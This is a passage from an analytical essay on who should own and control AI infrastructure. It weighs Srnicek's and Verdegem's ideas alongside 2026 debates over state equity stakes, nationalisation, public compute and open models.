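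*Rethinking data and rebalancing digital power* (Pavel, 2022), the report of the programme that commissioned Srnicek's essay, mentions a more direct method, acquisition. Microsoft bought GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in 2018, and IBM bought the open-source company Red Hat in 2019. Pavel thinks dominant companies may intend to extend their power to open-source software. She also agrees with Srnicek that data alone cannot explain the platforms' power.

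Srnicek gives good reasons to think that open-source software such as TensorFlow serves Google's interests, but it is useful to others too. A competitor can use TensorFlow and hire people who learned it, and a public AI project would very likely depend on open-source software.

The essay is a short diagnosis and does not include a design for a public computing service, though Srnicek may already have proposed one elsewhere. He ends by saying that anyone who wants to take back control from the technology companies must pay attention to "more than just data".

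### Verdegem's commons

Verdegem, a media scholar at the University of Westminster, does propose a remedy for all three causes. He wants to treat AI as a commons, a resource that people hold and govern together. Like Srnicek, he thinks that breaking up the companies could be counterproductive.

He recommends placing data in trusts, third parties that stand between the people who produce data and the organisations that want it. A trust may use the data only for purposes agreed in advance. This would solve part of the problem in the tumour example. Patients could place their scans in a trust that allowed cancer research and prohibited sales to insurers, though the trust would still need rules for anyone who wanted to withdraw.

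Governments would pool money for compute, nationally or internationally, and make the compute available to companies, public bodies and interest groups. Verdegem points out that universities in Britain and the United States used the first supercomputers, so public involvement would not be new. He would also give universities and public IT services enough money to keep skilled staff. Communities and workers would help decide which kinds of work AI should automate.

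Dealing with data, compute and staff together makes sense. If Srnicek is right about how they reinforce one another, a public data centre would achieve little without good engineers, and those engineers would leave if they had no data centre to work with.

Verdegem does not say how much this would cost, though a public service would not have to match the $344.2 billion that three companies spent in 2025, since medical research needs far less than a global search engine. Sharing compute is also harder than sharing data. Two hospitals can use the same scans at the same time but must take turns using a chip, so somebody has to decide who goes first. Verdegem draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities set rules for sharing pastures and fisheries. Those communities were mostly small, and their members could watch one another. An international computing centre would need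 more formal rules, which Verdegem does not supply.

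## AI companies, public compute and state ownership, 2023 to 2026

Verdegem published his plan in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2023 Google had spent $200 million developing Gemini 1.0, almost six times Srnicek's earlier estimate for AlphaGo Zero. In *Silicon Empires* (2025), Srnicek argues that AI strengthens the big technology companies instead of disrupting them.

### Four layers of the AI business

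The book divides AI into four layers, each dependent on the ones below it. *AI interregnum* (Čerkez, 2026), a review of the book, describes them as follows, from the bottom up.

| Layer | What it supplies | Who competes there |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips | Nvidia, with up to 92% of the market for graphics processors |
| Infrastructure | Data centres and cloud services | Microsoft, Amazon and Google, with about 64% of the market between them |
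| Models | Systems such as GPT, Claude and Gemini | As many as 96 organisations in 2023 |
| Applications | ChatGPT and other products | Many companies, in the least stable layer |

Companies try to profit from different layers. Amazon and Microsoft mainly follow what Srnicek calls an infrastructure strategy, collecting rent from cloud customers whichever model those customers prefer. OpenAI follows a frontier strategy, building the most capable general model it can for users to adapt to their own purposes. According to a review in Public Seminar, Google follows a conglomerate strategy, supplying AI tools for particular industries. Most companies combine these strategies.

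The big companies also gain influence over smaller ones without buying them, which Srnicek calls "control without ownership". Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI in 2023. They can also hire a start-up's staff instead of acquiring the company, which avoids a merger review.

Google is his best example. He discussed it with The Blockchain Socialist, probably in spring 2026, since he mentions Anthropic's Mythos model but speaks of GPT-6 as still to come. Google added AI to search and became one of the three leading developers, though many people had expected chatbots to ruin its search business. It makes its own chips, runs its own data centres and designs its models to suit them, so it can answer users quickly and cheaply. Anthropic had to divide its work among chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and was so short of compute that it limited how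 much customers could use.

### The 2018 forecast

Srnicek forecast that a few firms would own AI and rent it to everyone else, with Amazon and Google the most likely to do so in the West. He was about half right. Google both owns leading models and rents out AI. Amazon rents out a lot of computing power, but the leading models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic did not exist in 2018. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026.

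A newcomer of that size is a problem for the claim that AI merely consolidates existing power. Srnicek answers that Anthropic and OpenAI depend heavily on the larger companies. This was clearly true when he gave the interview, but the dependence may weaken. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's case to argue that a lack of money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to building more compute, even though the leading developers' plans cost far more than they make in profit.

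Anthropic's share sale raised about $81 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that one gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price the sale would pay for about 1.6 gigawatts. That is a lot of computing power, but the sum is modest beside the $220 billion that Amazon expects to spend on capital investment in 2026 alone. Anthropic would also have to buy the chips, and its current suppliers include two of its competitors. So far AI has enriched the established technology companies and added at least two powerful new ones.

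### Monopoly without network effects

Srnicek joked in the interview that *Silicon Empires* was a second *Platform Capitalism* in which "there's no platforms and far less capitalism". He meant that most AI companies do not connect groups of users as Facebook or Uber does. When a better model appears, people switch to it. He said AI so far has no network effects or lock-in to a particular model, although the companies are trying to create both.

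Srnicek's case for public ownership of Facebook started from natural monopoly, which depended on the network effect. A natural-monopoly case for public ownership of an AI company has to rest on the cost of compute instead, though he did not draw this conclusion himself.

That cost supports only part of the argument. A company trains a model once, however many people use it. If three companies each spend $200 million on similar models, a single supplier could save $400 million. But every answer also uses chips and electricity. Answering ten times as many questions takes roughly ten times as much capacity, so one huge supplier has no obvious advantage over three large ones.

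Training costs also recur far more often than the cost of a water main, which lasts for decades. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one replaces it. The public might reasonably accept some duplicated training if competition produces better models sooner.

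Nvidia comes closer to a monopoly than any model developer does, though Čerkez notes that other chip makers are slowly reducing its advantage.

Lock-in could still develop through personal data. Someone who asks the same chatbot about an illness, a holiday and a problem at work builds up a detailed profile, which they would lose by switching to another. Srnicek finds such profiles more worrying than those held by social networks, because they shape the advice people receive as well as the advertising. He wants data portability, which would let users take their data to another provider. If this worked, it would help keep the market competitive and further weaken the monopoly argument for public ownership.

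### Open models and bargaining

Srnicek said in the interview that the left should prevent AI from concentrating power and wealth, and make sure that it benefits workers or at least does not harm them. He did not call for nationalisation, but this is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, since the host asked him about open models and never about ownership.

His main proposal was a shared international stock of open models and the software needed to use them. Countries could contribute to it, and anyone could build an AI system from it without choosing between American and Chinese suppliers. An open model also limits what companies can charge, because customers can switch to it if prices rise too far. That limit may be quite high, because the most advanced open models need a cluster of expensive chips.

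He also wanted AI tools to be interoperable, citing the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Anthropic gave control of the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, which makes it harder for one company to close it. Srnicek warned that the protocol's eventual replacement might not be open.

He feared that the supply of open models would shrink as training became more expensive. Meta and Alibaba had kept their newest models closed, and he thought the roughly six-month gap between open and closed models might widen. In August, Schneier and Sanders still considered open and Chinese competitors only a few months behind.

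Srnicek doubts that superhuman AI will take over the world, but he thinks models could help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and he wants international supervision. Open models make supervision harder because no supervisor can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Srnicek admitted that he had no easy answer to this problem.

The shared stock could exclude dangerous models, but the companies would then keep the most capable ones to themselves. A public body could instead run these models on its own computers and decide who may use them. This is a good argument for public compute, though Srnicek did not make it.

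For workers, he emphasised bargaining over how employers introduce AI. Meta was reportedly recording its employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and eye movements, and he noted that a company could use this kind of data to train their replacements.

He took a similar view of protests against data centres. He thought bans would achieve little, because a company turned away from Maine could build in Texas. But the threat of refusal lets a town demand a better electricity grid, protection from higher bills and a proper share of tax. This gives residents some control without ownership, at least until the company has what it needs from them.

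### AI sovereignty

Srnicek gave three reasons why a country or region might want AI sovereignty. A foreign supplier might cut off access, a domestic company is easier to regulate, and some of the profit stays at home. The second reason responds to the problem he had raised in 2018 of governing companies based elsewhere.

He nevertheless criticised Europe for spending on everything at once. It might put $200 billion into a frontier model, he said, and see a better one appear three months later. He was also unconvinced by models built for particular European languages, since the next general model might handle all of them well. In *Silicon Empires*, Srnicek follows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in arguing that spreading a technology through the economy matters more than inventing it first, which may eventually favour China over the United States.

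Brookings (2026) supports his doubts. It finds that almost no country can control every layer of AI, because a few suppliers dominate important parts of the supply chain, from minerals to chips.

Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, launched in April 2026, is small compared with the country's existing dependence on American technology companies, which held an estimated £8 billion in government contracts (UKTN, *The UK's AI future depends on more than compute*, 2026). The Bennett School at Cambridge (2025) asks whether British policy will produce sovereignty or "managed dependence". Public services tend to buy from established companies, so British developers lack large, reliable customers. Moving some of those contracts to British developers might help them more than another investment fund would.

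### State equity stakes

In the United States, the debate in 2026 was about ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the threshold is $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

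The announcement promises everyone in America more than $1,000 from a 5% annual dividend. A 5% dividend on $7 trillion would be $350 billion, which is enough to pay that amount to about 340 million people. But the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments, because Amazon and Google both spent more than they brought in during the third quarter of 2026. The announcement also says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but a fall in their price would still shrink the fund and the dividend.

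In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, the senator justifies public ownership by arguing that developers built AI from humanity's books, code, art and conversations. This resembles Srnicek's argument that if a tumour detector is trained on the public's scans, the public should own it. A tax also avoids having to calculate each writer's share, which would be impossible. But the senator's argument has nothing to do with monopoly, since it would apply equally to fifty competing companies.

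The bill would also make large companies separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. Google would have to decide whether AI search belongs with Gemini or with its search business, and would lose some of the integration that Srnicek describes. He opposed break-ups in 2019 for much the same reason.

President Trump suggested a similar policy on 5 June, when he said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). The government already had a 10% stake in the chip maker Intel (Fortune, 2026). Trump described the idea as almost a partnership with the American public. Masnick (2026), who attacked the plan in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism*, wrote that by July OpenAI was reportedly discussing a 5% stake.

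In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders share the senator's aims but object to his method. They argue that a government that owns shares gains when their price rises, so it has a reason to weaken regulation and encourage careless uses of AI. They cite Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. They would use taxes to share the wealth instead.

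This is a serious problem for anyone who, like Srnicek, prefers ownership to regulation because a public owner could give a company a different aim. A fund that pays dividends to voters has a strong incentive to keep the company focused on profit.

State shareholders sometimes put other goals ahead of profit. The Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But this is more an example of presidential control than of democratic control. *Silicon Empires* describes the same administration as a willing partner of the AI companies, helping them with land, energy and tax breaks, and a financial stake in those companies would bring the two closer.

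The Sanders plan also faces a constitutional objection. A post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog hosted by Reason (2026), argues that taking half the stock would violate the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. The bill calls the transfer a tax, and a court would have to decide whether that exempts it from this requirement.

### Full nationalisation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wanted to go much further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), published by the news site Zeteo on 30 October, he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. When some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should receive nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry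 for national defence.

Ackerman and Srnicek both object to a few companies holding so much power. Ackerman's case, however, depends on the models being dangerous, and would be just as strong if twenty companies made equally dangerous ones. He credits several recent books, none by Srnicek, with inspiring the column, and says that none of them proposed nationalisation.

Confiscation would face an even more direct Fifth Amendment challenge than the Sanders bill. Ackerman also complains that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, but nationalisation could give that state complete control of AI, the outcome Srnicek feared for public platforms.

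Others would wait for a crash before taking AI companies into public ownership. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that taxpayers should own the industry if they have to rescue it. Schneier and Sanders propose turning OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if investors reject them. Researchers would work in something like the existing national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the computers as a utility.

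Treating compute as a utility fits Srnicek's account of infrastructure well. But Schneier and Sanders start from the opposite problem to a monopolist's excessive profits. They think the best models are so alike that competition may leave no company with a profit. Their condition has not been met for Anthropic, whose shares rose 17% on the first day of trading. They would also reduce researchers' pay to civil-service levels, and Srnicek's 2020 essay suggests that many might then leave for a company with more money and more chips.

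The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett proposed nationalising only parts of the AI industry. According to Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, they compare AI to nuclear technology, warn that a few firms could turn economic power into political power, and argue that publicly funded research and public data entitle everyone to a share. Khanna rejects their case, arguing that a state can guard uranium but cannot recall software already on millions of laptops, and that government laboratories would probably be slower. He accepts that the safety argument has some merit for the most capable models, but sees little reason to apply it to data centres or small applications.

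Srnicek's argument about cost leads to public ownership of data centres, because a government worried about dependence on expensive equipment would want its own. A government worried about dangerous capabilities would instead want control of the laboratories.

### Public compute and publicly built models

In June, Schneier and Nathan Sanders preferred an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions would build and run models that compete with private ones. Companies would have to match or beat the public models to win customers. The writer Ezra Klein has proposed something similar, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The government has no business in AI*, which opposes the idea.

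Switzerland already has such a model, Apertus, which public servants and university researchers built on an existing public supercomputer using appropriately licensed data. It does not seriously compete with the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but Schneier and Nathan Sanders consider it far better on transparency and compliance with European rules.

This approach is more promising for AI than for social networks because AI models don't depend on network effects. Apertus can be useful to someone whose friends don't use it. But the lack of network effects also makes it easier for users to leave, so a public model would need repeated investment to keep those who want the best performance, which is the expense Srnicek warned Europe about. It could more realistically serve schools, courts or hospitals that value openness and do not need the most capable model.

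Public models could also supply the shared stock that Srnicek wants, and several countries could split the cost. Schneier and Nathan Sanders distinguish such models from "sovereign AI", a term they say big technology companies often use to sell products to governments. A state can pay for a data centre on its own territory and still have little control over what runs there.

### Rejection of state control

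Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, rejects both full nationalisation and partial stakes. In his essay for the institute, he argues that officials would protect favoured companies, slow innovation and weaken the United States against its rivals. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

Thierer calls AI one of the most competitive technology sectors in history. This is fair for models and applications, where several of today's leaders were recently unknown, but much less convincing for chips and cloud services, the layers on which Srnicek bases his case.

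He also criticizes utility regulation, Srnicek's minimum demand. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that a commission responsible for an industry comes to equate the public interest with that of the companies it supervises. Kahn later ran the board that regulated American airlines and concluded that the only effective remedy was to abolish the board.

Regulators do not always become so friendly. According to Public Seminar's account of Srnicek's book, from late 2020 China fined its technology companies, blocked mergers and stopped Ant Group's $34 billion share sale. The government disciplined the companies without having to nationalise them, but few democracies would want their government to have that much discretion.

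Thierer's most troubling objection is that a government with a stake in an AI company could press it to change its models' answers. He points to American officials who have threatened broadcasters over their news coverage. Srnicek's 2018 safeguards, encryption and a law like the one protecting letters, were meant to stop officials from reading private data and would not stop them from influencing a chatbot's answers. A public AI service would also need editorial independence, perhaps like a public broadcaster's, and outsiders would need enough access to the model to verify that independence.
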